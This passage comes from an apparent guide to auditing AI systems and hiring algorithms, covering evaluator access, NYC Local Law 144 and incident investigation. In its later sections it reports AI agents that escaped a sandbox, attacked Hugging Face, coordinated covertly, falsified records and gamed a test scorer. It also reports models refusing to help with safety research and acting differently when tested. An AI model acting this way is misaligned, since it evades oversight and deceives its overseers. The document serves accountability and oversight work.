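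Contact with staff also falls well short of what was promised. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. That could deter people who have something to report, especially after the October dismissals. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

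Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. It also said it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

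### Security, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have real security reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, consulted 39 experts and identified seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords or keys, accidental exposure, and accounts that still work after an evaluation ends. Even someone who can only send queries may learn to bypass a model's safeguards or reconstruct some of its abilities.

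Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

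Privacy matters most with logs and training data. A chatbot's logs may contain what users have confided about their health or legal problems, and a welfare agency's files describe people who had little choice about providing the information. Trade secrets are a particular concern in frontier AI because evidence about risk may also help competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is partly a safety argument if faster AI development is itself dangerous, but the redactions also protect the company's commercial lead.

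Reviewers can meet most of these concerns without giving up the evidence:

- **Secure rooms.** The reviewer works on the auditee's premises, on devices that cannot copy files out. This protects model weights well, but the reviewer must be able to keep notes and test results.
- **Supervised queries.** The reviewer writes an analysis, and the auditee's engineer runs it on the full data while the reviewer watches. The reviewer receives totals instead of personal records, but should check the code and the number of records it covered.
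- **Limited accounts.** Each account opens only the agreed material, records what its user does and closes on a fixed date.
- **Confidentiality terms.** The contract lists the kinds of facts that the auditee can redact, and lets the reviewer say how each redaction affected the conclusions.
- **Time to repair.** The auditee can fix a dangerous flaw before the reviewer publishes it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI includes this in its principles for assessors. The delay needs a fixed end, or the auditee could use it to bury the finding.

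Limiting an embedded reviewer's account conflicts with the purpose of embedding. Security specialists want each person to see only what a task requires, but a reviewer cannot request a document without knowing it exists. A sensible compromise is to give the reviewer a complete index of files, models and message channels, and restrict only the most dangerous contents. The reviewer can then challenge a refusal without seeing the material.

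### Access without evidence or independence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) objects that an evaluator may see everything in a company and still have no reliable way to measure the danger. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

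Lie detectors scored lower on unfamiliar lies, which supports this objection, since full access did not help the simulated auditors much when their test was wrong for the problem. But the objection is a reason to publish more evidence and improve the tests, and evaluators need access to do both. Cotra worries that society cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on evaluators' private judgments, and the heavy redactions in METR's November assessment illustrate the problem.

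Embedding can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some such employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client company would normally have to withdraw from its audit.

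METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how a cooperative relationship can affect a report. METR needed a fairly strong reason to contest a redaction, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and omitting a weak claim is often good practice. But readers cannot tell whether an evaluator with no continuing relationship would have made the same choices.

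Gyges probably goes too far in dismissing the arrangement altogether. In its November review, METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already crossed its own warning threshold, and an evaluator beholden to Anthropic would have had reason to avoid doing that. One disagreement does not prove independence, and Anthropic can still end the arrangement. It would be safer to use embedded evaluators alongside outside reviewers who have less access but nothing to lose by criticizing the company, and to let each group check the other's findings where it can.

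### An access request to adapt

The request below suits a welfare or hiring tool, and a reviewer can extend it to a frontier model by expanding item 5. The numbers in it are illustrative. The reviewer should send the request before agreeing to a timetable. It should state the question each item will help answer, because a company can more easily refuse a request that seems to be made out of curiosity.

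1. **Index.** Within five working days, provide a list of every version of the system used since 1 January 2025, with the data sets, logs, test results and internal message channels that concern it.
2. **Preservation.** From today, do not delete or alter anything on that list. Keep a working copy of each version.
3. **Queries.** Allow 10,000 test cases on the live version, with the score as well as the decision. Allow the reviewer to submit some of them through ordinary accounts that the auditee cannot identify.
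4. **Decision logs.** Provide all decisions from the past 12 months, with the system version and any change made by staff. If privacy law prevents this, let the reviewer choose a random sample or supervise an analysis of the full set.
5. **Model internals.** Provide the hidden layer nearest the output for a sample of test cases. If the auditee refuses, it should explain why and offer an alternative that answers the same question.
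6. **Training data.** State the sources, dates and labels, and let the reviewer examine a random sample that the reviewer has chosen.
7. **Documents.** Provide unredacted risk assessments, failed tests, complaints and records of the decision to use the system.
8. **Staff.** Allow private interviews with people whom the reviewer selects, including front-line staff. Tell all staff in writing that they may contact the reviewer without informing a manager, and that the auditee will not punish them for doing so.
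9. **Security.** State any rules on premises, devices and notes before work begins. The reviewer will close all accounts and delete personal data on an agreed date, but will keep the evidence needed to defend the findings.
10. **Refusals.** Answer each request within five working days. Give reasons for any refusal and name a board member who can reconsider it. The reviewer will publish a list of refusals and explain their effect on the conclusions.
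11. **Publication.** The auditee has ten working days to correct factual errors and propose redactions of personal data, security details or specific trade secrets. It cannot change the conclusions or prevent publication.

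## Checking transparency duties

Access to an organisation's records lets a reviewer compare what the organisation tells people with what it does. A disclosure can fail in four ways, which the reviewer should test for in the order below, because nobody can check the accuracy of a notice that the organisation never published.

| Test | Evidence that settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the disclosure exist? | Dated copies of the notice or web page, and an internal list of systems that shows where the duty applies |
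| Is it complete? | A comparison with every item the law requires, and with the organisation's full list of systems and data |
| Is it true? | Raw data, logs and contracts from which the reviewer can recalculate or confirm each statement |
| Can the people affected find and use it? | Trials in which such people look for the disclosure and try to act on it, and records of their complaints |

New York City's Local Law 144 has had problems at every stage. It took effect in July 2023 and made the city the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Academic researchers and state auditors have since examined how employers and the city apply it.

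### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit reports how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them. It also gives impact ratios, which compare each group's rate with that of the most favoured group. The employer must post a summary on its website.

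The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) also requires employers to give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Candidates may then ask for an alternative selection process, which the employer can refuse unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with very poor ratios if it publishes them.

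The employer also decides whether the law applies to it. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

Suppose two employers buy the same software, which scores applicants out of 100. The first rejects everyone who scores below 60, so it needs an audit. The second doesn't need one, because it tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than experience or an interview. If the second employer's recruiters are busy and never open applications that scored below 60, both employers treat applicants the same way, but the law protects only those who applied to the first.

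### Why a missing audit did not prove a breach

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to look for the required disclosures in October and November 2023, as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

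These numbers look like mass disobedience, but Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing disclosure:

- The employer uses no automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has not heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has had an audit but chose not to publish the result.
- It sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
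- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

The first and sixth reasons are lawful. The third is lawful if the employer has read the definition correctly. An employer that uses a covered tool while it looks for an auditor is breaking the law, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that reads every application by hand. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. The public can count the employers that show they have complied, but cannot tell which of the others have broken the law or how many the law covers.

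When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

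The count was still low a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they knew of by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit among them.

A reviewer with legal powers can settle questions that the students could not. The reviewer would ask for a list of all recruitment software, the vendors' contracts, and the scores and outcomes of past applicants. If an employer says the score is a minor factor, the most useful cases to check are those of applicants with strong experience and low scores. If recruiters rejected nearly all of them without reading their applications, the score probably outweighed everything else.

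Lawmakers could also make employers' silence easier to interpret by requiring each employer to declare every year that it uses no hiring tool, or to name the tools it considers exempt and explain why. An inspector could then check the declaration. Wright and colleagues would go further and define covered tools by their function, however much weight the employer says it gives them. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, goes part of the way by covering tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. However, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the law requires notices but not bias audits.

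### Whether the published audits were complete and true

The audits employers published were suspiciously good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the study, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators and courts often start to suspect discrimination. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

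Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The largest penalty for a single violation that lasts all year is $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost far more. This incentive does not prove that employers choose which audits to publish, since some may have dropped their worst tools. Either way, the published audits are not a reliable basis for estimating how fair hiring software is in general.

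The reports themselves also omitted 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups, because the city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule has a statistical justification, since a rate based on a handful of people can mislead. But it also means that a report can comply with the law without showing how the tool treats Native American applicants.

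Employers can also exclude periods from the data if they disclose this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. To check a published ratio, a reviewer needs the underlying applicant records, including those from the excluded periods, and should recalculate the ratio from them.

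The city's own checks were much less demanding. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, then examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and rechecked the same companies. The Comptroller's December 2025 report identified at least 17 possible breaches. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

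The department had a formal enforcement workbook and an arrangement for technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but used neither for these reviews. The 17 are only potential breaches, and some may have innocent explanations. But the department's reviews offer little assurance, because they missed most of the points a second reader questioned.

All 32 companies had published something, so the recheck could not show how many others were concealing a tool. A posted summary also does not show whether its figures match the decisions real applicants received.

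### Whether applicants could find the notice or complain

The students in Wright's study had training and knew what they were looking for, but often failed to find it. They clicked through an average of 17 pages in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. Employers had put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Of the documents that students thought might be audit reports, only 31% were.

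Applicants who found a report would have struggled to use it, because none of the reports contained enough information to help them decide whether to apply. Only three notices listed the types of data the tool used. Applicants also have no way to compare the tool with the human recruiters who might replace it, because the law does not require anyone to measure the recruiters' bias.

The complaints system had similar problems. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

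In June 2025 the department's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not expert in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources for this work (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The lack of money was a real constraint, but the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because most applicants never learn that software rejected them, and those who suspected it and called 311 would probably have reached the wrong office.

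A reviewer can run the same kind of test cheaply. They might ask 20 job seekers, including some who use screen readers or speak little English, to find the employer's notice, explain it in their own words and request an alternative process. If only six succeed, the notice does not work, even if it was carefully drafted. The reviewer should also file a few test complaints and follow each until someone answers it.

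### What the city has done since the audit

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking and more use of the technology office's experts. It would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process to look for breaches when no one had complained, or commit to investigating all the possible breaches the auditors had found. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under null compliance, though, such evidence will rarely appear unless someone looks for it.

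Accounts differ on whether the department can investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempts it. Timko and Schmidt's later account seems more reliable because it draws on the Comptroller's review. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) adds that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas.

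The department has become more capable in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the city has given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

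No case against an employer under Local Law 144 seems to have become public since the audit, although inquiries and settlements can stay private. In August, Washington Legal Foundation still considered it uncertain whether the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection would carry out the recommendations. In July, the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* showed the same rule that took effect in 2023, so employers still appear to have the discretion that caused null compliance. Through the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the Council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

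### Testing a public register for omissions

Some governments publish a register of the algorithms they use. New York City's agencies report theirs every year, and the city says its March 2026 report listed a record number. The Comptroller found in a follow-up audit that the city still had no complete inventory, partly because it relies on agencies to report their own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June, but that by September the city had announced little beyond a budget for six posts.

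A record number of entries in the register may mean that agencies report more honestly or that they use more tools. To find out which tools are missing, a reviewer has to use other sources to build a second list of the tools agencies use.

| Source | What to look for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement records | Known vendors, and words such as "score", "matching" or "prioritisation", since a contract may never mention AI | Free software, in-house tools and features added to existing products |
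| Budgets | Licence renewals, data-science posts and computing costs that match no registered system | Tools that cost little or sit inside a larger contract |
| Staff interviews | What appears on screen when a caseworker opens a file, and why some files come first | Automated steps that staff never see |
| Decision letters | The source of each amount, score or reason in a random sample of letters | Systems that select people for checks without writing to them |

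Interviewers should avoid asking staff whether they use AI, because a caseworker may know the tool only as "the red flag". Decision letters take the most work to check, but they lead reviewers to the systems that matter most to the public. If a letter says a claimant's case needs "further verification", the reviewer should find out who or what decided that.

A reviewer can roughly estimate how many systems belong on a register by comparing it with a second list, such as the systems found in a search of contracts. Suppose the register has 70 entries and the search finds 40 systems that belong on it, 28 of which are already there. The register then covers 70% of the systems found in the contracts. If it covers the same share of all systems, the total is about 100 (70 × 40 ÷ 28). The reviewer can name 12 missing systems and should expect roughly 18 more that appear on neither list.

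This method assumes that a system with a contract is no more likely than any other to be on the register. But both the reviewer and the agency's register staff will probably notice a large purchase more easily than a spreadsheet built in-house. If so, the true total is probably higher than the estimate, so interviews and letters are worth the effort even after a successful search of contracts.

The reviewer should ask the agency to explain each omission. The agency may have a lawful exemption, may define "algorithm" narrowly or may not have known that the system existed, and each reason calls for a different correction. The reviewer should also check a sample of existing entries, because a register can list a system but misdescribe what it does.

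### What developers disclose about their models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses what it pays the workers who label its data. In the first edition, in October 2023, ten developers averaged 37 points out of 100 (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition and covers 13 companies. They averaged 40 points, with IBM scoring highest and xAI and Midjourney lowest. The 2025 scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones because the new edition added indicators, made several others harder and assessed some companies for the first time.

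The index is good at showing whether a disclosure exists, and its fixed list of indicators reveals gaps, because a company cannot earn a point for training data by writing at length about its values. But the scorers judge what companies say and cannot inspect payrolls, data stores or computing logs. A company could therefore earn the point for data workers' wages by publishing a false figure, while one that paid well but published nothing would not earn it.

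According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted reports on their own models. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that take part can explain where information is and may disclose more, so part of the difference in scores may reflect willingness to help the scorers. The 2025 index describes models from that year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

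Public documents may also become a less complete record of what companies have disclosed. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that developers increasingly share information privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Private sharing may give a regulator more information, but users and outside researchers don't see it.

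A reviewer with access can use the index as a list of claims to verify. They might pick ten statements that earned a company points, giving priority to those that affect safety or workers, and trace each to its source. To check a wage claim, they would need contracts and payment records from the labelling firms as well as the developer's own accounts, because the published figure may leave out workers employed by a subcontractor.

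## Checking safety claims and investigating incidents

To check a claim that a model is safe, the reviewer has to test the developer's reasoning as well as its facts, because the claim cannot be checked against records the way a claim about wages can. After an incident, the reviewer must also work out what happened.

### Four ways to test a safety claim

Suppose a developer says that its chatbot will not help anyone plan a poisoning, because it refused 99% of 500 dangerous requests. A reviewer can check this claim in four ways:

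- **Check the evidence.** Read the requests and replies. The requests may be crude, or the graders may have counted a vague but useful answer as a refusal.
- **Repeat the test.** Send the same requests to the version that customers use. A different result could reveal an error or a later change to the model.
- **Run a different test.** Write new requests, perhaps in other languages or spread over a long conversation.
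- **Examine the safeguards in use.** Send some requests through ordinary accounts, then find out who receives the alerts and what they do about them.

Repeating a badly designed test only reproduces its flaws, so a reviewer with little time should prioritize reading the evidence and running a different test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

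METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning actions of its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report and asked the company more than two dozen questions. It then rated 15 of the report's claims on whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed.

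METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims. It was mainly concerned that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, which would make the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment less reliable. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

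In the private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that the published score probably overstated the model's ability at sabotage. The disclosure made the model look slightly safer, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments.

In May METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one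 who put it at 45%.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also noted that following up only on the worrying answers could bias the result in a reassuring direction, although it saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

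METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because it had tested the model itself and months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. This is a good reason for reviewers to judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it. METR's extra evidence applied only to Opus 4.6, so Anthropic could not have used the same survey to clear a stronger, unreleased model.

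Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but did not, and it made no redactions.

### A government test of sabotage

METR mostly examined Anthropic's evidence, whereas the UK AI Security Institute ran new tests of a similar risk. Its *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examines whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The institute simulated the company's working environment and varied the purpose of the research, how freely the model could act and whether the model faced replacement.

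The institute found no confirmed cases of sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, sometimes because they objected to its direction. An open refusal is easier for a company to spot than sabotage, but the company still doesn't get the help it asked for. These findings apply only to the scenarios the institute wrote, and developers have since replaced these models.

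### An alarm that did not stop the test

The breach of Hugging Face shows why a reviewer should examine how people respond to an alarm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI later published a technical report on what went wrong.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff responding to a second alert discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI shut the service down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Between 11 and 13 July its agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

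Reviewers would learn more by triggering a harmless alert without warning, and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the test, than by checking only whether an alarm exists. OpenAI had an alarm, so it would have passed the second check.

### Notification

An investigation can begin only when someone outside the team responsible learns of the incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

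OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the breach under California's SB 53. The law gives large developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, as Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models* explains. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists four kinds of incident:

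- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

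The breach caused no known deaths or injuries, and no damage near the law's threshold for a catastrophe, so deception was the only remaining ground on which OpenAI might have had to report it. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* seems to oversimplify when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law also requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI therefore had a reasonable but contestable argument that it did not have to report the breach.

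When disclosure is voluntary, the public cannot tell how common such incidents are. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but thinks there is more to do.

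Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents faster, within 72 hours of learning of them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that supplies technology to governments, the 72-hour report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The 24-hour report goes to the police or another public safety authority, which may be able to protect people in time.

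Carahsoft dates the duty from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as dating the duty a year later. Developers would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

If both laws had covered the breach and the reporting period had started on 20 July, Illinois would have required a report by 23 July and California by 4 August. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly before either date. A shorter deadline would not have led to a report of the warnings in June and early July, because the staff who saw them did not treat them as a serious incident. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois law's core requirements as substantially the same as California's, so the Illinois law may miss similar events. A better trigger for reporting would be a specific fact that staff can recognise, such as a model reaching the internet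 without permission, even if no harm follows.

Lawmakers also need to decide which reporting system should receive such cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system. The July breach was both a safety failure at OpenAI and a cyberattack on Hugging Face. With separate reporting systems for safety and security, each system might have received only one company's account.

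### Preserving the evidence

Investigators need copies of the logs, the messages and the exact version of the model before engineers repair or retrain anything. OpenAI kept the storage of the service it shut down on 5 July. After the breach, it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. This preserved the model but prevented the outside investigators from questioning it.

METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, joined them under contract. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt estimate that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the relevant agents' activity (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Fortune asks why OpenAI failed to preserve the rest (*OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).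 Wijk and colleagues attribute the gap partly to automatic resets of the agents' working environments.

OpenAI did not copy the agents' messages until 20 July. By then, agents had gained enough control of the system to alter them. Wijk and colleagues think tampering is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

State officials have tried to protect the evidence that remains. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve it, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

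### Agreeing the scope

Like an auditor, an investigator should be free to widen the scope if the evidence leads elsewhere. METR and Redwood had no such right. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only in tests?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the main events, and in what order did they happen?
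4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did the agents take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did the agents collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to the behaviour?

Six of the questions resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI requested the seventh. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts the investigators read were from 7 July or later.

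The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from their report, except for the general scope and terms of the work.

### Interviews and reconstruction

Investigators should interview the people who made the important decisions as well as those who can explain the data. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine researchers, mainly about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the data. An investigator with a wider remit would also have questioned the staff who let the test continue on 27 June.

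The data improved because the investigators kept pointing out gaps. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Choosing transcripts this way can make agents look more intent on attacking Hugging Face than they were. For the final visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used a shared message board, which brought the total to about 1,300, counting transcripts in both sets once.

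To check whether their data left out any agents, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other investigators could easily copy this check, which does not rely on the company's claim that its data are complete.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but say they might have missed it.

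Even so, the investigators established a good deal:

- About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.
- The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.
- They tried to conceal their cheating from the test's automated scorer, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small and obvious trials.
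- The test contributed to the behaviour, because many of its tasks were impossible by mistake and the agents looked for ways to cheat instead.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce answers. This changed the public account of the breach, as OpenAI had first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face because it might hold the answers.

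### Causes and recommendations

An accident usually has an immediate cause and earlier ones that allowed it to happen. METR and Redwood mostly explained what the agents did and why. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded:

- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether it was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI says agents had used unapproved message boards since May;
- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards;
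- the full extent of the security breach, including the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July;
- the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI covered several of these matters in its own report. It found, for example, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods, which may have reinforced the behaviour. METR and Redwood did not see that report before publication or check its claims. So although outsiders have reported on the agents, the public still relies mostly on OpenAI for information about the company itself.

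A good recommendation names a cause, a change that would address it and someone who must respond. After the breach, OpenAI made its own recommendations, promising changes to security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says its production safeguards cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A reviewer should test this new safety claim like any other. Above all, the reviewer should check whether those safeguards now run during internal tests, since OpenAI had switched them off when the breach happened.

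### Was it a full inquiry?

Critics say the terms ruled one out. Fortune cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The Fortune article calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to cooperate. Goyal and colleagues use the case to argue that nobody has settled how much authority auditors should have, even after serious incidents.

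OpenAI's control over the text is part of the problem. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

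The investigators consider the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access before its own inquiry had finished, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when they found gaps. It had no legal duty to cooperate and could have offered much less, and a hostile response to their report might lead the next company to offer nothing.

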